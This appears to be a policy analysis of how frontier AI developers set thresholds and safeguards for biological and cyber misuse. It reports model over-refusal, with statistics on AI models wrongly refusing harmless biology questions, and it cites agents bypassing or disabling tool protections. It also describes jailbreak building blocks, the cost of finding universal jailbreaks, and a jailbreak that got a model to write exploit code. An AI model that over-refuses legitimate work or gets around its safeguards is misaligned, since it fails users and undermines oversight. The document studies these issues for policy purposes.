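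Besides safety, the Forum's brief cites proprietary concerns as a reason to keep training data private and to share custom benchmarks only with trusted networks. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that developers' methods and results are often very opaque, and doubts that information hazards fully explain this. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies to develop STREAM, a public standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used STREAM to compare reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and found that each included useful details the others had left out. If one company can safely publish a kind of detail, danger alone probably doesn't explain why its rivals omit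 it.

Companies could reduce the conflict by withholding dangerous test questions while publishing the categories of request they refuse and the proportion of harmless questions they block by mistake, neither of which the Forum's tiers cover.

### When an agent does the work

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) covers agents that operate specialised biological software, such as programs for designing proteins or analysing genomes. The Forum expects two kinds of risk. An agent may help people with little training use tools that normally require expertise, and it may help experts create more dangerous threats than they could without it.

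Most of the advice is tentative. Developers "may be well-positioned" to add safeguards, which for riskier work "could include" access restrictions, extra authorisation, logging and human review. They may also consider giving trusted users access first. The Forum is more definite about testing and monitoring. It says evaluations need to examine how agents use tools over many steps, and developers should monitor agents differently from chatbots because the warning signs may be spread over many actions. It also cites experiments suggesting that protections built into individual tools are not enough, since agents may bypass or disable them.

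If the student asked an agent to count living cells in microscope images, the request would be largely outside the brief's scope, since the brief does not focus on tools for harmless classification, interpretation or quality control. But an agent that can also order materials or run design software might have to pass checks that a chatbot would not. Each company still decides which tasks count as higher-risk.

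### Testing novices in a laboratory

All these documents depend on an estimate of how much a chatbot helps someone who lacks training. The Forum helped pay for the largest trial so far to measure this. In June 2025, its *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* announced that the Forum and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, were funding the trial.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which the non-profit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models ran without safety classifiers, the automatic filters that might have blocked some answers. Over eight weeks,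 participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no laboratory instruction.

The participants attempted five tasks. The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was whether participants completed the three tasks that model the core of producing a virus: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and making a virus. For safety, they worked with a virus that cannot replicate by itself. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

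Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to suggest that AI helped or hindered. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, though this narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%.

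Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have somewhat reduced novices' chance of success or more than doubled it. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. At the observed success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The trial makes a very large effect unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one.

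In a companion survey, experts and experienced forecasters had expected higher completion rates, predicting that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn laboratory techniques by watching someone.

The Forum had promised that an independent advisory board would review the trial's results before publication and decide whether to release them. But Hong and colleagues report that the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the board, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* lists Meserole as a member. The researchers say that the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct, and the board did authorise the release of a result that weakens the case for strict rules. Still, Meserole,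 who heads the Forum, helped decide whether the public would see evidence about the industry's own products.

### How strict the result allows a common rule to be

The trial gives little support for refusing to help with routine methods. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, so a refusal would deny students useful advice while barely slowing determined attackers. So few people in either group succeeded at the harder tasks that the trial gives much less guidance about them.

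The study is also out of date as a guide to what models can do. Participants used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived partway through. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that newer models continue to score higher on biological benchmarks. AI can also help novices much more with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. Those tasks did not require steady hands or sterile technique, so both results can be right.

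The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a future trial found a larger effect, with AI making novices five times as successful. They associated that result with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

One of the trial's co-authors argues, in an article for the evaluation group METR (2026), that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. Four new frontier models came out while this trial was running, and effective filters take months to develop. The article also points out that early use gives companies time to reduce mistaken refusals of scientific questions. This is a good argument for preparing and testing safeguards, but a weaker one for applying them broadly from the start, especially if every major developer does so at once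 and the student has no alternative.

Anthropic had already acted as a precaution. In May 2025, a month before the trial began, it provisionally declared that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its lower chemical and biological threshold, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. That model was among those available in the trial. The trial does not prove Anthropic wrong, partly because nobody has agreed whether making novices 1.4 times as successful counts as "significant" help. But companies that impose restrictions before they have the evidence need a way to relax rules that turn out to be too strict, and none of the Forum's biological briefs sets out a procedure for this.

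### No agreed measure of a good safeguard

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, finds that developers also have no agreed method for judging whether safeguards work, comparing them between models, or deciding how to strengthen them as models become more capable. The paper presents its authors' views and has not had formal peer review. The Forum had already published a taxonomy of safeguards in July 2025, but it lists techniques and does not provide a shared measure of their success.

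GovAI makes seven recommendations. Developers would report results on common benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, and the proportion of harmless prompts that their safeguards block. They would also report how easily people can bypass the safeguards and what a model can do after a bypass. Because a company may sell the same model with different protections on different platforms, developers would assess each major version separately. They would state in advance how protections should increase with a model's abilities, and explain how they reassess those protections when new findings emerge. Vetted researchers would get special access, with extra oversight wherever a company relaxed its restrictions. GovAI acknowledges that current tests focus on the model itself and provide much less information about account checks or monitoring after release.

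The Forum's briefs do not ask developers to publish the proportion of harmless prompts they block, which is the figure that would help the student most. Measuring it requires agreement on which questions are harmless. SecureBio describes its own attempt to classify questions in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026). Experts wrote 542 prompts and sorted them into a narrow group of the most dangerous topics, topics that verified researchers should be able to ask about, and harmless or nearly harmless questions that everyone should be able to ask. A question about dying cells in a teaching laboratory would seem to belong in the last group, but filters can still block harmless questions.

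If every developer reported how often its models helped attackers and how often they refused harmless questions, the student could choose a provider that answers them, and companies would have a reason to make their refusals more precise.

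## Cyber risk: common thresholds and a shared scale for jailbreaks

Sorting harmless requests from dangerous ones is harder in cybersecurity than in biology. A student whose cell cultures are dying never needs to make a virus, but an engineer at a water utility may need to do the same things as an extortionist, such as finding a flaw in the pump-control software and showing that someone could exploit it. They differ in purpose and in whether they have the utility's permission, and a chatbot can't verify either from the wording of a request.

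Refusing the engineer also has different consequences, because when a defender finds a software flaw first, the maker can repair it for every customer. Nothing comparable protects everybody from a new pathogen within days. The boundary also moves quickly. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an ability that looks advanced today may become ordinary defensive practice later, as people discover new flaws and patch old ones.

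### Common thresholds in different words

The Frontier Model Forum says its cyber workstream aims to develop "common approaches to capability and risk thresholds". Its technical report of 13 February 2026 describes those approaches most fully.

The report begins with threat modelling, which means working out who might use a model for an attack and how. A developer starts with a severe outcome, such as the sabotage of critical infrastructure, and breaks the attack into steps. It states its assumptions about the attacker's skill, tools and resources, then looks for the steps where attackers normally get stuck. If the extortionist can easily learn which pump software the utility uses but can't write code to attack it, help with the code matters far more than help with the research. The developer can then test the model's ability to write such code and design a safeguard for that step. Done properly,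 this would narrow refusals, because the developer would have a reason to block one kind of help and allow the rest.

The Frontier Model Forum reports an emerging consensus on two capability thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with limited expertise conduct sophisticated attacks, and the second if it can carry out an attack from beginning to end without human help. The firms' own thresholds, as of January 2026, fit this consensus only loosely.

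| Firm | What a model has to be able to do |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Give a moderately skilled person material help in discovering valuable new flaws and automating attacks on them |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Break into a well-protected corporate network automatically, exploit critical unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can repair them, or cause widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud |
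| Microsoft | At its "high" level, give someone of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks |
| OpenAI | At its "high" level, remove obstacles to large-scale operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |

Only Amazon and Microsoft mention the attacker's skill in these thresholds, and Amazon assumes an attacker who already has an undergraduate's understanding of the subject, so "limited expertise" overstates what the six firms agree on. Only Meta includes mass fraud, which Anthropic treats as outside the scope of its cyber filters. As with the biological thresholds, "significant" help has no agreed meaning, and the Forum reports only limited agreement on what counts as a well-defended target. Most of the frameworks leave out highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, although the Forum accepts that they may be able to do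 the most harm.

Measurement varies even more. The Forum's partial list includes nine public benchmarks that members have cited in their cyber evaluations. None is listed for all six firms, and seven are listed for only one. Developers also run exercises in which AI agents attack simulated systems, but they equip their agents differently, which makes the results hard to compare. Two firms could test the same model, apply the same threshold and reach opposite conclusions. This is mildly reassuring for anyone worried about a cartel, because such a loose consensus leaves each firm free to decide when to restrict its model, but it also means the consensus adds little authority to any particular refusal.

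### Safeguards and the small utility

For models that cross a threshold, the Forum describes layers of safeguards much like those in its biological taxonomy, again without recommending a combination. Developers can train a model to give a safe partial answer instead of refusing outright. For example, it might explain how a type of attack works and how to prevent it. Small detectors called probes can monitor a model's internal activity for signs that it is about to produce attack code.

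The report acknowledges that filters handle dual-use requests badly. Judging intent would often require information about who is asking, what system they are targeting and whether the help would remove a real obstacle to an attack. An attacker can also divide a harmful task into parts that look innocent.

Developers therefore turn to vetting. The Forum's example of a vetted partnership, which simulates attacks on water treatment plants to improve their defences, is close to the engineer's case. But people can fake credentials, and the Forum warns that smaller organisations may lack the staff and money to meet strict requirements. The engineer's utility might not get the access that a large security company probably would, even though the utility may need the help more.

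The cyber report improves on the biological documents in one respect, by suggesting that safeguards be tested with requests a model should answer in full as well as requests it should refuse. A developer that did this would learn how often it turns away legitimate users, though the Forum does not ask it to publish the result.

The report deliberately leaves out jailbreak prevention. Four months later, a jailbreak took one member firm's leading model off the market.

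### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon, another member firm, had reportedly bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and write code to exploit them. According to *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security practitioner newsletter Resilient Cyber, Amazon's cloud business passed the report to the government, and officials saw a risk to national security if malicious actors gained such abilities.

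Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access worldwide. The measure was aimed at exports, but it also cut off American defenders.

Anthropic then tried the reported demonstrations on other models. Several less capable ones could reproduce them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic described the bypass as a borderline case involving routine defensive work. The company had an interest in that conclusion, but anyone with the Amazon report and access to those models could repeat the comparison.

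Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, verified this result. On 30 June, 18 days after the controls began, Anthropic announced that it was redeploying Fable 5. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on 3 July that the model was available to users worldwide again.

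Amazon and Anthropic had both signed the Forum's agreement to share information about jailbreaks. Neither Anthropic's July post on the redeployed model nor the Resilient Cyber article mentions sharing under that agreement, so it is unclear whether Amazon shared its finding that way before it reached the government. Either way, the dispute ended in a shutdown despite the agreement.

### What the redeployed model refuses

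When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it published a list of what the model's cyber filters should block, divided into four categories. The filters should block every request in the prohibited use category, which includes ransomware and the sabotage of water and power systems. Another category, high-risk dual use, includes writing attack code, penetration testing (an authorised attempt to break into a system) and security assessments of industrial control systems. The engineer's request belongs in this category for at least two reasons. Anthropic expects to block such work until it can better ensure that only legitimate users have access.

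Low-risk dual use includes finding flaws that other models or tools can already find. Benign use includes repairing known flaws, debugging and analysing logs. The engineer could in principle ask Fable 5 to repair the pump software, but could not ask it to prove to the managers that the repair was necessary.

The filter may block even permitted requests. Anthropic uses what it calls a safety margin, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It says it still blocks "a large fraction" of low-risk requests, along with some benign ones. The Resilient Cyber author triggered the filter while using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks, and the system switched the conversation to the older Opus 4.8.

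Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, but lets it find the rest. Its hazard policy therefore depends on its competitors' products. If a rival releases a model that finds harder flaws, Anthropic has a reason to allow more. But if all the leading developers withhold the same ability, the comparison doesn't change and each has a reason to keep withholding it, so they could end up with a lasting common restriction without ever agreeing on one.

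### A severity scale modelled on software flaws

In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Better filters will therefore not eliminate jailbreaks, so developers and governments have to decide which ones to treat as emergencies.

The software industry's standard measure of a security flaw's severity is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a scale from 0 to 10 that lets vendors, security teams and regulators compare flaws. Anthropic set out with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in its Glasswing cybersecurity programme to draft an equivalent for jailbreaks.

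The draft that Anthropic published in July is called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level should be several times as serious as the one below it. A jailbreak's level depends on four axes:

- **Capability gain** measures how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools and information they already have. The score falls if the model's output is so unreliable that an expert has to sort good results from bad.
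- **Breadth** measures how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation** measures how little effort, and how little skill with AI models, someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks.

The scorer adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. Reviewers can raise that level but not lower it. They might raise it because the jailbreak exposed a serious new flaw in widely used software, because the developer has no quick fix, or because the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with others.

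The jailbreak scale and the Forum's thresholds emphasise different attackers. A jailbreak that helps only beginners scores lower on capability gain than one that speeds up experts, yet help for beginners is one of the two dangers on which the thresholds are based.

### Scoring an invented jailbreak

Suppose a tester finds a phrasing that gets a model to identify a flaw in an old version of the pump-control software. The scorer first establishes what the jailbreak unlocked, which is the ability to find that one flaw, and then asks what an attacker could have used instead. If every common scanning tool already detects the flaw, the capability gain is zero. Scoring stops there and the jailbreak is CJS-0, even if the phrasing is widely available online and works on the first attempt. It is unclear from the draft whether reviewers could still raise the level after scoring stops.

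Now suppose that the flaw is new, no other tool or model can find it, and the model also writes code that exploits it.

| Axis | Facts of the invented case | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The model reliably produces something no other tool can | Well above zero, so scoring continues |
| Breadth | The phrasing works for this flaw only | Zero |
| Ease of weaponisation | One prompt is enough, and it takes no special skill | High |
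| Discoverability | The tester needed months to find the phrasing and has told only the developer | Zero |

The sum of the four scores sets the minimum level. If thousands of utilities use the software, reviewers would have good grounds for assigning a higher one. If someone then posts the phrasing online, the discoverability score rises to its maximum. Once ordinary scanners can detect the flaw and supply equivalent attack code, the capability gain falls to zero, and a new assessment would give CJS-0.

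Anthropic makes the same point with Log4Shell, a real and very serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been severe, but one that revealed it today would add nothing. A jailbreak's severity level therefore applies only on a particular date.

Under the zero rule, the jailbreak that led to export controls in June would probably have scored CJS-0 if weaker models really could do everything that the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do.

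### From Anthropic's draft to the Forum's version

As of early September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum had not published a severity scale. The clearest change in its November version is that a draft by Anthropic and its partners became a document of the industry's joint body. The Forum also set a deadline for outside comments, which Anthropic had invited by email without setting one.

The method seems to have changed less. Ferreira describes the Forum's proposal as a CVSS-style rating based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond closely to three of Anthropic's four axes. Ferreira does not mention the fourth, discoverability, but the summary is too short to show whether the Forum dropped it or changed how it counts.

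The scale only grades jailbreaks, but members could base a joint restriction on it if they agreed how to respond to each level, for example by suspending a service or widening a filter until they had dealt with the jailbreak.

### Can anyone measure severity this neatly?

The history of CVSS gives some reason for doubt. Resilient Cyber cites research showing that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone is no better than choosing at random. A CVSS severity score doesn't show whether attackers are exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed to them. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing its repair requirements for federal agencies on CVSS and adopted a broader decision method.

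Jailbreak scores have the same weakness. A bypass in a customer-service chatbot matters much less than the same bypass in an agent that controls a company's live systems. The organisations that deploy the models would have to adjust the scores for this difference themselves, and Resilient Cyber expects that most won't.

The scores also depend on estimates that experts find difficult. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change the risk factors in a single attack scenario. They gave estimates in two rounds, discussing their disagreements in between, and their confidence varied greatly. Reviewers who have to grade an unfamiliar jailbreak within days are unlikely to do better, and adding their scores together would hide their uncertainty.

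In the scale's defence, it has only five broad levels and doesn't offer the decimal precision of CVSS. Even a rough common measure would help a company and a government that otherwise have no shared terms for disagreeing. This defence is good as long as people use the level to start a discussion, but much weaker if a level automatically triggers a shutdown, because a small disagreement on one axis could then decide whether millions of people keep their access.

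### Firms that grade their own flaws

A developer has an interest in rating jailbreaks of its own model as minor. Resilient Cyber compares the arrangement to software vendors maintaining their own system for scoring vulnerabilities.

Anthropic's rule that reviewers may only raise a level is a partial answer, because it protects the calculated result but not the four scores used to calculate it. A company that graded its own case could avoid a high level by scoring the capability gain as zero. The safeguard would be much stronger if an independent team scored capability gain, or if the company published its comparison with other tools so that outsiders could repeat it.

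Resilient Cyber would prefer the scale to move to an organisation with wider participation, such as OWASP, which is known for its rankings of common software security risks. OWASP is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author is a founding member of that project and acknowledges the bias. The project's other founding members include people from NIST and the US National Security Agency, but also from Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Developers would still have influence there, but they would share it with more people who don't sell models.

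Outside scales can also measure something different. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026), from the AI security group 0DIN, describes a score from 0 to 10 based on how much prohibited content a jailbroken model produces. By that measure, a model that repeats well-known dangerous instructions could do very badly. Under Anthropic's approach, the same output might count for nothing, because an attacker could already find it elsewhere. Both measures are sensible, but the choice between them largely determines which incidents look serious.

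### A safe way to report

Outside researchers can check a company's grading only if they can test its models and report what they find. Gleave argues in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that they often can't. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete ways to report jailbreaks, some programmes require overly broad confidentiality agreements, and developers grade submissions by criteria researchers can't see. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. Even with those contacts, FAR.AI has found that companies dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee any action.

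A published scale would at least give researchers criteria to cite when a company dismisses a finding. Anthropic has also opened a channel on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit suspected cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Gleave credits the channel for not requiring a confidentiality agreement and for allowing coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher and the company agree on when to publish. This answers much of the objection, but only for cyber jailbreaks at Anthropic.

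However, the discoverability axis gives researchers an incentive to publish jailbreak techniques. A technique scores lower if the researcher keeps it confidential, which may reduce the pressure on the developer to fix it. Publishing it raises the score but also the danger. A developer could avoid this problem by committing to repair deadlines that don't depend on discoverability.

In comparative tests, FAR.AI found that safeguards differ greatly between companies (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026), which makes independent testing even more important.

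### Who gets to call a jailbreak serious

A common scale could have restrained the government in June. Anthropic could have asked officials which axis the jailbreak was severe on, and officials could have demanded proof that weaker models did the same things. The public evidence that the government overreacted comes mostly from Anthropic, and officials may have had information they did not release. Even so, if officials had been required to give reasons on agreed terms, they would have found it harder to justify cutting off every user, including people who used Fable 5 to defend their own systems.

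The same terms would give the firms the power to decide which dangers count. Capability gain compares a jailbreak with what is already available, including other companies' models. If five developers release models that will all write a certain kind of attack code, a jailbreak that gets a sixth model to write it may score zero. A weakness shared by the whole industry would then look normal. An official who asked whether the ability was dangerous, not just whether it was new, could reach a different conclusion.

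One US proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have government bodies, rather than companies, set hazard levels and the safeguards that each requires. These bodies would be NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. Independent examiners would check that developers complied. Public control would remove the firms' conflict of interest, but it wouldn't guarantee good grading. In June the government apparently treated a capability of much weaker models as a special danger of Fable 5. The engineer would be better served if whoever scored a jailbreak neither sold the model nor could suspend it.

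## Checking whether users still have another provider

Under the rules Anthropic published in July 2026, Claude Fable 5 should refuse to write attack code for the engineer at the water utility. How much this refusal matters depends on exit, a user's ability to escape one provider's rule by going to another provider. The engineer loses only an hour if another capable model will write the code, but if they all refuse, the engineer may never manage to show the utility's managers why the software must be removed.

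Anyone who compares the Forum's members to a cartel assumes that they have become similar. They could be similar in their written policies, in the requests their models refuse, or in how well their safeguards resist a determined attacker. Being similar in one way doesn't imply being similar in the others. Two companies with the same policy can train models that answer different questions, and a simple trick may still get past the safeguards of a model that refuses often.

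### Policies are similar on paper

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve developers, including all six members of the Forum. It checks for nine elements, such as capability thresholds, conditions for halting a release and oversight. Five of the six members' policies have all nine, and Amazon's lacks only a condition for halting development. The six non-members' policies range from four elements at Cohere to nine at G42. Ten of the twelve policies cover both cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.

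Governments are partly responsible for this similarity. Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such policies, and METR points to matching provisions in the EU's code of practice and a California law. The policies also differ in important ways. Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a rival's equally capable model could affect whether Meta's model meets them. xAI, which is not a Forum member, relies much more heavily on numerical benchmark scores.

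Policies also change quickly. METR's comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and its *Published company policies* now lists five later versions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model becomes too dangerous, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. The members have therefore converged on a looser rule about pausing.

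Seven outside experts graded nine developers for the index. The safety frameworks of the four Forum members received grades from B- (Anthropic) to C- (Meta), and those of the five non-members received D to F. On paper, then, members resemble one another more than they resemble non-members.

### Models refuse very different questions

SecureBio's benchmark provides the best evidence on what models actually refuse, at least in biology. According to *BioTIER*, SecureBio put its 542 questions to 52 models from ten developers, ten times each, between April and July 2026. By its classification, models should refuse 398 of the questions when an ordinary user asks them and answer the other 144. It counted a refusal when a developer's filter blocked the exchange, or when at least two of three AI models judged that the answer left out what the question asked for. Several AI firms helped pay for the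 benchmark, although SecureBio says its funders had no part in designing it.

Refusal rates on the 398 risky questions ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. There were only ten questions that all 52 models consistently refused, the closest the industry came to a universal rule. SecureBio retested four leading models in July.

| Model | Developer | Risky questions refused in May | Refused on 2 July |
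|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic (member) | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google (member) | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI (non-member) | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI (member) | 67.2% | 52.3% |

The gap between the strictest and the most permissive of the three members' models was 49 percentage points in May and 43 in July, and the non-member's model fell between them in July. Google and OpenAI also moved in opposite directions, which would be unlikely if they were following a common rule. But the changes also mean that users' options for switching to another provider can narrow within weeks.

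Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly refused 23.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 21.3%, mostly on topics that border on dangerous ones. Since GPT-5.5 refused no more than about 2% in May, at most about 2% of the harmless questions could have been refused by all three members in the table. If Claude refuses to help the biology student with the dying cells, another member's chatbot will almost certainly help.

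A professional virologist is in a worse position than these figures suggest. SecureBio classifies 149 of the 398 risky questions as dual-use research that verified scientists should be able to ask about, but its scoring still treats refusing an ordinary user as correct. If a model refuses a scientist who has good reasons for asking such a question but lacks verified access, the refusal therefore counts as a success for safety. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which a developer applies the benchmark to its own model, cautions that a high refusal rate does not show the harm done by refusing legitimate requests.

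A strict model usually refuses nearly everything that a more permissive one refuses, and many other questions too. A user who moves from a strict provider to a permissive one will therefore usually get an answer. An attacker will too, and gains little from trying more models after finding the most permissive one. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 risky questions, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388.

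Models already varied in this way in spring 2025, when *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 of them on 500 attempts to obtain dangerous help and 500 harmless counterparts. On scales from 0 to 100, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14 for risk and 22 for over-refusal, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66 and 1.4. OpenAI's o1 scored 22 and 5, so it was fairly close to Claude on risk, with about a quarter of the over-refusal. Strictness leads to some over-refusal, but much less for some developers' models than for others.

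### Safeguards differ even more in strength

An attacker who meets a refusal can try a jailbreak, so FAR.AI tested how easily jailbreaks work on four models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, such as role-play, encoded text and false claims of authority, mostly adapted from public sources. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways, and the researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

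| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The dollar figures describe the cost of searching with FAR.AI's own tools. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* stresses that a model with no failures is not certified as secure. If 1,000 random attempts find no universal jailbreak, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.4%. The researchers also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which can be more powerful.

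Even so, Google's model was at least 50 times cheaper to break than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. More than a year earlier, all three companies had signed the Forum's agreement on sharing jailbreaks. Whatever they have shared has not made their safeguards equally strong.

A model's refusal rate is also a poor guide to how well it resists attack, because one model can refuse fewer questions than another and still be harder to jailbreak. GPT-5.5 refused far fewer of SecureBio's risky questions in July than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5.

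The member firms therefore differ much more than the cartel charge implies. Their policies are similar, but when one refuses a biology request, the user can often get help from another. There is less evidence about the engineer, because neither SecureBio nor FAR.AI measured how often models refuse legitimate cyber requests. The current differences between firms also don't show what would happen if all six adopted the Forum's unpublished practice documents on model outputs.

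### What a common rule does to the odds

If the firms did become alike, a user wrongly refused by one would be more likely to be refused by all of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of five providers has a 20% chance of wrongly refusing a legitimate request. The chance that all five refuse is 0.032% (0.2⁵) if their mistakes are independent, but 20% if they all follow one identical rule and so make the same mistakes.

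Suppose each of the five providers lets a dangerous request through with probability 0.1. If they decide independently, the chance that all five stop it is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%, so an attacker who tries them all succeeds 41% of the time. If they all apply the same rule, the attacker succeeds only 10% of the time, because every provider refuses the same requests.

Real firms fall between these extremes. One way to represent this is to assume that a common rule decides some share of requests and each provider decides the rest independently.

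| Share of requests under a common rule | All five refuse a legitimate request | At least one answers a dangerous request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.032% | 41% |
| 10% | 2.0% | 38% |
| 25% | 5.0% | 33% |
| 50% | 10% | 25% |
| All | 20% | 10% |

In relative terms, most of the harm to legitimate users comes with the first small amount of uniformity. A common rule that covers a tenth of requests makes them about 60 times as likely to be refused by every provider, while barely lowering the attacker's chances. In percentage points, though, full uniformity lowers the attacker's chances by more (31 points) than it raises a legitimate user's risk of being refused everywhere (20 points).

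Which comparison matters depends on the number of requests of each kind and the harm each mistake does. Suppose users make a million legitimate requests and a thousand dangerous ones. Moving from independent decisions to an identical rule would stop about 310 more dangerous requests, but it would also leave about 200,000 more legitimate ones unanswered by any provider, or roughly 645 for each dangerous request stopped. That would be well worth it if the dangerous requests could lead to a pandemic, but clearly not if they concerned information anyone can find in a textbook.

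Developers who pool their expertise might also write a better rule than any of them would alone. But that rule would have to wrongly refuse at most 0.032% of legitimate users' requests to leave as few of those users without help as five flawed but independent providers would.

The real data from July allow a check on how closely the models' decisions are related. If the four models in SecureBio's second test had refused independently, about 75% of the risky questions would have been answered by at least one of them. If the strict models had refused everything the permissive ones refused, the figure would have been about 48%, the share that GPT-5.5 answered. The actual figure was around 60%. The comparison is approximate because SecureBio counted a question as answered if a model refused it at most six times out of ten. But it suggests that these models already make many of the same decisions,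 although they differ greatly in strictness.

A common rule can achieve less when every provider's safeguards have the same gaps. Most of the 52 models answered every question on one dangerous topic, which SecureBio doesn't name for security reasons, and even the four strictest answered up to 83% of them. If every provider misses the same 5% of dangerous requests, applying their existing rules more consistently won't reduce an attacker's chance of success below 5%. A common test set that left out the topic could even make the gap last longer, because developers would have no reason to check for it.

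Differences in quality between providers matter even more. In another invented case, four providers let through 2% of dangerous requests and a fifth lets through 90%. If they decide independently, an attacker who tries all five succeeds 90.8% of the time. If the four careful providers adopt one identical rule, that rate falls only to 90.2%. Bringing the fifth provider up to the others' standard would reduce it to about 10%, even if all five still decided independently.

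### The case for uniformity

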